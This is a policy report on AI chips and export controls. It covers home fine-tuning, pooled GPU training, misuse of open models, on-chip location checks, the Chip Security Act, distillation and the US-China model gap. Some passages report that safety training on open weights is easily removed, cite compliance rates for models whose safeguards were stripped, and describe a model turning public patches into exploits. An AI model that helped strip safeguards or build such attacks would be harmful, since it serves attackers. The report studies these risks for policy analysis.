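Adapting a finished model is much easier. Training all the parameters of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 430 GB of memory, but users can freeze a compressed copy and train only a small set of added parameters, often on a single card. A clinic can use this method to adapt a model to its own records without sending them to anyone. Users can also undo safety training, which AISI says is often easy once someone has the weights.

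A data centre can also run far more copies of a model than a few consumer cards can. If one RTX 5090 can serve ten copies of a small model at once, a group that wanted 10,000 copies working together would need 1,000 cards, which would amount to a small data centre. The cards would cost $2 million at their launch price and draw 575 kilowatts. Matching the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would take about 4 million of them.

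### Pooling home computers

Volunteers have lent their computers to scientific projects for decades, and in principle they could train a language model the same way. If 10,000 people each ran an RTX 5090 at 20% utilisation for 90 days, their cards would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, more than 80% of the computation used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

But their home internet connections would be too slow for ordinary training methods. Computers that train copies of one model normally exchange their updates after every step. For a 27-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, each update is 54 GB. A network card in DeepSeek's cluster could send that in about a second, while a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would need six hours.

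In 2023, Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets each participant train alone for around 500 steps before sending an update. A run of 250,000 steps would then need 500 exchanges, or 125 days of uploading at six hours each. Compressing the updates could shorten this to a few weeks.

Memory is harder to get around. Full training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 32 GB card can train a model of only 2 billion parameters. Larger models would have to be split between computers in different homes, which would need to exchange data constantly. Volunteers also switch off their computers, and some might send false updates.

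The best-known training runs over the internet have therefore used data-centre chips. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The run used about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 2% of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. Home computers could contribute more to reinforcement learning, because each can generate its own attempts at a problem and send back only the text.

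Pooling consumer graphics cards could eventually help an open community build a model without a large company. It is a poor option for criminals or extremists, because they would have to recruit thousands of strangers to build a model worse than those they can download for free.

### Extremists

Pilot results from a counter-terrorism benchmark, published in July 2026, show what models will tell a would-be attacker. Testers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Around a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would provide. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Compliance was 89% and 100% for two open-weight models whose safeguards had been removed by third parties.

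These results may understate the problem, because each test consisted of a single question and a real user could keep trying. However, the benchmark measured what models will write and how much it adds to public information, not whether the reader could carry out the plan.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a CSIS paper by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, draws a less alarming conclusion from how terrorists behave. Most groups avoid new methods because failure can expose or discredit them, and guns and common types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the last decade. Byman and Subrahmanian expect the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", making less skilled attackers modestly more competent. They expect AI to matter more for propaganda, recruitment and fraud.

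CSIS's view fits the record of organised groups better. It applies less well to people acting alone, who have more to gain from a patient AI adviser because they have no trainer or accomplice. The team behind the benchmark has counted more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI gave practical help. These cases show that attackers use these tools, but some of the attackers would probably have killed people anyway.

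Attackers can get help from AI without owning a gaming card. CSIS describes a case in which Indian investigators say a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosives. ChatGPT runs in data centres, where OpenAI can refuse requests, close accounts and give records to the police. If someone runs a model at home, the only records are on their own computer. As companies get better at catching misuse of their services, more attackers will have a reason to switch to running models at home.

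### Criminals

Hackers have more to gain than terrorists, because a model can do much of the work itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, which many criminal groups could afford. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found in August 2026 that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

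Most of this work runs on rented servers, and renting is cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the Anthropic models it used for comparison.

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and governments.

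Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts them, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### The rule that caught the RTX 4090

The US chip rule of October 2023 exempted gaming cards with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800. The RTX 4090 was just above that limit. It performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 5,285. Nvidia could no longer sell it freely in China, although BIS let exporters of powerful gaming cards use a quicker notification process instead of applying for a full licence.

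In late December 2023, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with 11% fewer active cores:

| Card | TPP | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 32 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 24 | 1,344 |

The 4090 D kept all of the RTX 4090's memory, so a Chinese user could run the same models and get answers at nearly the same speed. It also had twice the TPP of the H20, which had to meet the stricter limits for data-centre chips. Nvidia repeated the approach in 2025 with the RTX 5090 D, but a second version released that August had less memory, which cut the largest model it could hold from about 40 billion parameters to 27 billion.

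BIS had a good reason to include the fastest gaming cards. A Chinese company can fill servers with them, as the large orders for RTX Pro 5500s in 2026 suggest. A TPP limit can slow training on such cards, but it does little to restrict what one person can run at home.

To do that, a government would have to set a very low limit on memory. Bartlett's compressed model fits on an RTX 3060, a card from 2021 that sells second-hand for about $300. The rule would also have to cover Apple's computers and ordinary PCs with plenty of main memory, and it would not affect the cards and models people already have.

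Checks on buyers would be expensive too. If makers sell 35 million desktop graphics cards a year, a $25 buyer check on each sale would cost $875 million, nearly all of it spent checking people who want to play games, edit video or study. A criminal could still buy a used card, or rent a better one by the hour.

Controls on the models could cost far less, because only a few companies publish the most capable open weights. A government could ask those companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, while they can still withhold it. The White House set up a voluntary review of this kind in 2026 for certain closed models, but according to The Next Web, it does not yet cover open ones.

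## Location checks and other controls built into chips

Most export rules take effect when a company sells or ships a chip. After that, US officials have to rely on paperwork and inspections. A control built into the chip could keep working after the sale. Software can already estimate a chip's location from how long its signals take to arrive, and in November 2026 Nvidia began requiring some of its foreign customers to use such software. Controls that would count or stop a chip's calculations are still at the research stage.

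### Finding a chip by timing its reply

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored in it and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server also measures how long the reply takes.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most five for each direction:

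greatest distance = 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The chip is usually closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and signing takes time. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 km to the maximum possible distance.

Singapore is more than 2,000 km from the Chinese mainland, so a chip that answers a landmark there within 10 milliseconds cannot be on the mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to answer a landmark there within 1.4 milliseconds to show that it is not in China. That leaves very little time for signing the reply and for delays in network equipment. Using several landmarks can narrow the area further.

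A slow reply proves much less than a fast one about where a chip is, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. A chip that does not reply may be in China, or its owner may have unplugged it for repairs. Someone therefore has to decide how many missed checks should trigger an inspection.

Cheating is difficult because a relay between the landmark and a distant chip adds delay. But microwave links carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would conclude only that a chip replying within 10 milliseconds is less than 1,500 km away. A smuggler who managed to extract a chip's key could also answer from a computer near the landmark. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the method harder to fake than satellite positioning and cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several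 years.

Location checks suit a common kind of smuggling, in which chips are declared for one country and sent to another. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with papers listing Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations. If the chips in those servers had been required to respond to a landmark in Singapore, missing or slow responses would have given investigators a reason to look.

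A timing check cannot show who is using the chip. TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* gives the example of a server that stays in the same room while its operator rents it to a different customer. The result of the check does not change. The US rule on remote access therefore still depends on data centres checking their customers.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

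Nvidia had privately demonstrated location software by December 2025, when it called the feature an optional update, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The feature became part of Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring data-centre hardware that went on general release in May 2026.

Customers install an open-source program on their servers to send readings to Nvidia's cloud service. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), citing The Register, reports that the readings include temperature, power use and network delay, and that a certificate in each chip signs them. The program can only read data, so Nvidia could see a chip in a forbidden country but could not switch it off, as Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. TecnoAndroid's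 *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the service works with three chip generations but can cryptographically confirm the authenticity of only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The readings are therefore weaker evidence for older chips such as the H100 and H200.

Nvidia first pressed cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol by making it a condition of official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia extended the requirement to all companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing, known as neoclouds. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement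 starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to companies that refuse.

Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. The company had sold 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so 100,000 is about 1.4% of that total. It would be fairer to compare it with the number of chips in foreign neoclouds, but Nvidia has not published that number. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 chips.

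Making the software mandatory partly answers Jacobs's criticism that a smuggler could decline to install it, because a neocloud that wants more chips now has a reason to comply. But the requirement does not cover front companies that claim to buy servers for their own use. Nvidia plans to keep inspecting customers' sites, which could catch some of these companies.

### Meters, linking limits and licences

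Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term (needing only engineering work), requiring research and development (plausible but without a working prototype) and speculative. These are the ratings for the main controls inside the chip:

| Control | Purpose | What the chip needs | Readiness, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by timing | shows the greatest possible distance | signing key, secure software | near-term |
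| Metering | counts operations | a counter its owner cannot alter | requires R&D |
| Linking limit | slows data between chips outside an approved group | links that recognise approved chips | speculative |
| Expiring licence | slows or stops the chip without a renewal | a licence checker tied to essential circuits | requires R&D |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) | proves or enforces compliance with rules that can change | a second processor in a sealed enclosure | requires R&D |

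The H100 already has counters for its operations, data traffic and power use. But Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can get at them. A more secure design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

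of the H100's transistors. Ansari thinks the blocks would probably have to be larger to resist known attacks, such as reading a key from tiny changes in power use.

Counting operations on each chip is also not enough to enforce a training limit. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 10^21 operations in 30 days. Ten thousand of them perform 10^25, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. Each chip's meter would show the same number whether the 10,000 chips had trained one large model or 10,000 small ones, so an inspector would also need a reliable record of which chips had worked together.

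Limiting the bandwidth of links between chips would address that directly. One proposal, which came out of a BIS request for comments, would hold each chip to less than 1 GB/s outside an approved group. The network cards in DeepSeek's H800 cluster carried 50 GB/s. However, Ansari cites research suggesting that developers can now train large models with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If that worked for a model like DeepSeek-V3, 0.5 GB/s would be enough, so the limit would not stop the training run. Nobody has published an analysis of which limit would block the training of leading models but still allow ordinary scientific computing.

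An expiring licence would let a government restrict a chip even after it had disappeared. Under one scheme, a chip without a valid licence would drop to 1% of its speed. A smuggled chip with a 90-day licence could still run at full speed for up to three months, long enough for a large training run. Shorter licences would reduce that time, but a failure in the renewal system would then slow legitimate data centres sooner.

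A FlexHEG, the most ambitious design, would put a second "guarantee" processor between the AI chip and everything outside it. This processor would check data going in and out, keep signed records and apply rules that the responsible governments could update. If someone opened the enclosure, it would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip. Passing all data through the extra processor could slow the AI chip, and no published study has measured by how much. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible but say that strong physical security could take several years.

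These designs can be useful without being unbreakable. Ansari argues that a company trying to avoid a fee will give up if tampering costs more than complying. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably break into individual chips, but altering thousands that way would be very expensive. The government would gain more by introducing a hidden flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip produced.

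### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The most detailed recent version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he proposed in June as an addition to the annual defence bill.

Under that text, Commerce would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that goes abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip to China or another country of concern. Commerce could accept location checks based on timing, regular inspections, or written confirmation from an American company that it still controls its chips. Oracle, for example, could probably confirm, without installing anything, that its chips in Malaysia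 were still there. So the act could become law without making location software compulsory.

The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a lock that disables the chip outside an approved area, or physical changes to the chip. It covers only data-centre products, not gaming cards or Jetson modules. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage against foreign chipmakers.

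Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and then up to two more to require them. If the act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, but a stronger one might not be due until December 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, writes that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones. The dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case are a good argument for surprise inspections.

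Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to add the act to the final defence bill. Congressional leaders had made few changes but had not released the final wording by the next day. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

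The same package is due to include two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access. The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking machines. Separately, the Senate has passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines in smuggling cases, as *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports.

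Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) says Representative Bill Foster will propose in 2027 that every advanced chip be required to verify its licence before it connects.

### Security, trust and privacy

Chip companies first argued that location checks might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the checks, but put nothing in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a small team had built a working version for the H100 within a few weeks. Nvidia has made its own software compulsory, which largely settles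 whether the checks are feasible, although nobody has yet tested the software against large numbers of determined smugglers.

Nvidia also raised a security objection, saying in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a serious objection to expiring licences. A thief with the government's signing key could keep smuggled chips running, and an attacker who blocked renewals could slow thousands of data centres at once. The objection is much weaker against timing checks, which need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Any extra program on a server can have flaws, but customers can inspect Fleet Intelligence's code.

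Buyers may distrust the chips anyway. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained backdoors. Nvidia denied it, and neither TRT World nor PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* mentions any evidence of backdoors. The accusation also served China's policy of favouring domestic chips. But a few months later Nvidia announced software that could locate its chips, which gave suspicious buyers a real capability to cite, even though customers had to install the program themselves.

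The commercial damage is probably small while buyers outside China have few alternatives to American chips, but it could grow once Huawei can export in quantity. Location checks could benefit some buyers. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to recommend where it could relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms, so a Malaysian data centre that can prove where its chips are might get new ones sooner.

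Privacy depends on how much data the check collects. A location check needs only a signature and a time, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service also records power use, memory traffic and how busy each chip is. Ansari reports that programs have identified AI training from similar data with 95% accuracy. Nvidia, or anyone who broke into the service, might be able to tell when a customer had started a large training run. A law could avoid this by requiring only the signed reply, and someone other than Nvidia could operate the landmarks.

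Millions of AI chips are already in use. Software can locate many of them because the H100 and its successors contain signing keys, but the chips' owners have to install it, and smugglers will not do so for chips that are already in China. Location checks can therefore make it harder to smuggle more chips into China but will do little about those already there.

### Features chosen now, chips of the 2030s

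Controls delivered as software can reach existing chips within months, while those that need a new circuit have to wait for the next chip design. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If companies started in December 2026, the first chips with metering would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and most data centres would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

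Rapid growth could shorten the second stage. If the world's AI compute kept doubling every nine months, chips sold after a given date would provide

1 − 2^(−months ÷ 9)

of the total. That is half after nine months and 94% after three years. But the older chips would still work, and a government that wanted to train a model in secret could keep them.

A chipmaker could add the circuits now and leave them switched off until governments agreed on how to use them. This would save years if a control became urgent, and the circuits would use only half a percent of a chip's transistors. But China has accused Nvidia of hiding just such a dormant switch in the H20. The chipmaker would have to publish the design and let buyers test it, and some would still refuse to buy.

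The delay also matters because the United States can require these features only while most advanced chips come from companies and factories it can regulate, and that may not last. If China can make enough good chips by the mid-2030s, a feature that took eight years to spread would arrive too late to affect those chips.

### Checking an international agreement

If the United States and China agreed not to train any model above a certain size, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and measure electricity use, all of which Ansari considers possible today. But they could not tell from a power meter whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or running climate simulations, and neither government would let them read its models. A chip with a guarantee processor could sign a statement of how much computation went into a model without revealing the model.

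Both governments would have to trust that processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *Part III*, a report on international uses of FlexHEGs, that the governments could design it together or publish an open design for experts to check. If they distrusted each other too much for that, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs. The governments would still need an enclosure that both trusted.

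Inspectors would also have to check that the factory had followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose taking random samples from finished devices. If inspectors test a share p, and n devices contain a hidden flaw that the test can detect, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Testing one device in a thousand gives these results:

| Devices with the flaw | Chance of finding at least one |
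|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling would therefore work well against a state that needed thousands of altered chips to train a large model. It would often miss a state that needed only a few altered chips to fine-tune a large model, and stealing a finished model might take a single chip.

Chips without the feature would need a separate register. Otherwise, a government could collect them and train models outside the agreement. Aarne and Petrie think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every advanced chip sent abroad, but would not require it to. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because a future treaty would need it.

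Ansari points out that the controls that would help most with a treaty are the least developed. An agreement in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on inspections, electricity data and location checks. Governments would find it much harder to agree on a power to switch off another country's chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with their governments' consent but cannot shut them down remotely. A shutdown power might be more acceptable if a majority of member governments held it, but no one has worked out how this would operate. An agreement with China would also have to cover Huawei's chips, which US law cannot reach, so the Chinese government would have to require the same features in them.

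## The gap between models and the long-run arguments

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had about 14% of the world's AI compute, even counting smuggled and rented chips. On most measures, though, their best models were less than a year behind the best American ones. Supporters and critics of export controls both cite this gap between models, so it matters how large it is and how much of it comes from chips.

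### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. On its Capabilities Index, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap varied between four and 14 months. Later measurements disagree:

| Measure | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| US government tests, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
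| Artificial Analysis' index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | about 1.5 months |
| Epoch AI's index, July 2026 (preliminary) | Kimi K3 | about 5 months |

The first row comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026). It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

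On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference between these results and CAISI's comes from the choice of tests. GPT-5.5 and V4 were close in mathematics, but on a programming test that CAISI had never published, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 44%. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis' index showed a steady gap while CAISI's showed a widening one. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish.

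Moonshot was similarly selective with Kimi K3. It published results on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested hacking or biology. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated both July figures in the table. Artificial Analysis' index gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, which suited K3.

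K3's launch persuaded some observers that the gap had closed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cites reports that China is erasing the American lead this year, including one from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. But the same article reports that K3 fell from third place on Artificial Analysis' index in July to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released new models.

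By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the lag could grow to nine months, but notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models. In early December, Raschka estimated a lag of about three months using a different index.

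These lags are measured from the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. K3 was five months behind by this measure on Epoch AI's index. A forward-looking lag is the time a Chinese developer will need to match today's best American model. The forecaster scaling01 expected Chinese models to need 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected partners in April. The forward-looking lag is less certain because it is a forecast, but it is the one that matters to a government that wants to know how long an advantage will last.

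### Why a large gap in chips can mean a small gap in models

Epoch AI's data include estimates of how much computation went into training some of the models:

| Model | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
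| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about 1% of the computation. It also scored 13 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the computation, mostly because developers had found better methods in the meantime. These figures leave out the computation used in failed experiments.

A simple calculation shows how better methods shrink a lag. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the compute in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year. If algorithms also become 2.5 times as efficient each year, the rate that Pilz and colleagues reported for image recognition, a leader's effective compute grows about 10.5-fold a year. A follower who uses the same algorithms but has less compute is behind by

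lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(10.5).

A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute is then seven months behind, and one with a tenth is about a year behind. If algorithms did not improve, the follower with a tenth would be 19 months behind. The formula shows roughly why a developer with far fewer chips can stay fairly close to the leader as long as it learns new methods quickly.

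Chinese developers also develop their own methods. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that limited compute had made efficiency central to their research. For example, DeepSeek developed a form of attention that compares each token with fewer earlier ones, and Z.ai adopted it. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who follows open models closely, was surprised that the leading closed models had not pulled further ahead given their advantage in compute.

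Money affects the gap separately from export controls. Even if the US let it, Alibaba could not buy as many chips as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. It plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four US companies plan to spend $650 billion between them in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

American companies also have more researchers and pay them better. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that pay at Chinese laboratories is roughly an eighth of the American level and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chips have some influence on where researchers go, because researchers prefer to work where they have enough compute to try their ideas.

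### Training on rivals' outputs

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and many companies legitimately do it with their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines Chinese companies that distill American models without permission. These companies can collect finished answers, written-out reasoning or new practice problems from an American model. They can also have it clean their training data or grade their own model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

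Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lambert estimated that these contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, whereas Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to teach R1 by example. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models.

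Distillation directly saves its users little computation. If Claude used 100 billion parameters per token, generating 400 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10^22 operations, or 2% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. The main benefit is the quality of the answers, which come from a model that someone else paid far more to train. A company that distils an American model therefore gets some of the benefit of American chips without having any of those chips itself.

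Nobody knows how much distillation has narrowed the gap. CNAS argues that well-run companies would not put so much effort into it if it did not work. Chan considers it a serious problem but thinks it can improve a model only a limited amount, and points out that Chinese researchers publish real innovations. Chinese models do better on programming than on abstract puzzles, which could reflect heavy distillation or, as CNAS notes, a decision to focus on commercially useful skills.

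### What a test of the chips' effect would need

The cleanest test of how much chips matter would give two equally good teams the same money, data and access to rival models, but different numbers of chips. No one is likely to pay for such a test. To isolate the effect of distillation, CNAS would want to train a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, but it estimates that such training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Analysts also lack the companies' training data and the baseline models.

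The sudden restrictions on renting chips in November 2026 offer an easier test. They should affect developers that relied on data centres in South-East Asia more than those with their own chips. If the first group slowed down and the second did not, reduced access to chips would be the likely reason. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has already delayed releases for this reason.

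But the effect could be hard to see. Losing all rented capacity would cut China's compute by 24 to 36%. If training runs shrank in proportion, the formula above gives an extra lag of only one and a half to two and a half months. The July measurements of Kimi K3 differed from each other by more than that. Anthropic also announced stronger defences against distillation in October, so either those defences or the rule could cause a slowdown this winter. A convincing study would need each developer's compute before and after the rule, including the compute used for experiments, and a fixed set of private tests.

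### Denying chips to buy time

The case for denial depends on a short period in which a lead matters much more than usual. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this argument most directly. It predicts that AI powerful enough to change the balance of power between states will arrive by 2028, and argues that stricter export controls and measures against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because it competes with Chinese developers for customers and with other buyers for chips.

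Anthropic thinks a lead in chips compounds, because more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, which produce better algorithms and models, and those models then help with research. The company cites an estimate that the US would have 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened the rules. By the earlier formula, that advantage gives a lead of about 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range. A two-year lead would require 110 times as much compute, unless US research sped up and China's did not.

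The best evidence that research is speeding up comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it estimated that the rate had about doubled for well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

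METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that number. Staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes a co-founder as saying that the details could give others "a road map" for going faster.

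The finding strengthens Anthropic's argument and shows how a lag in months can mislead. Suppose a Chinese developer is seven months behind the American leader, and the leader doubles its pace but the Chinese developer does not. A year later, the backward-looking lag has grown only to nine and a half months, but the Chinese developer needs 19 months to reach the leader's current level. If the Chinese developer also doubled its pace, seven months after the leader did, it would stay seven months behind, but each month would represent twice as much progress as before.

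METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Chips still matter, because AI research assistants and the experiments they design run on them. But better methods can spread, and Chinese developers can use AI assistants too. MiniMax says one of its models helped train itself. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. Its report therefore supports the premise that AI can speed up AI research, but does not settle whether a lead in chips would keep a rival from doing the same.

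### Selling chips to keep a rival dependent

Supporters of chip sales to China say the sales fund American research and keep Chinese developers reliant on American products. The amounts have been small so far. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia's best quarter of licensed sales to China produced about $1.8 billion in gross profit, less than 1% of what Google alone expects to invest in 2026.

Unrestricted sales could bring in much more. If Nvidia captured the whole Chinese market of about $50 billion a year by selling B300s, it would supply China with 2.3 to 2.9 million H100-equivalents a year. That is roughly all the compute ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, so the US can earn significant money from these sales only by giving China a significant amount of compute.

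Foreign dependence on American chips might be worth more to the US than the revenue from selling them. A country that relies on these chips has a reason to avoid a confrontation with the US, which could stop deliveries in a crisis. But the buyer would keep the chips it already had, and Beijing has tried to prevent such dependence by limiting imports. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

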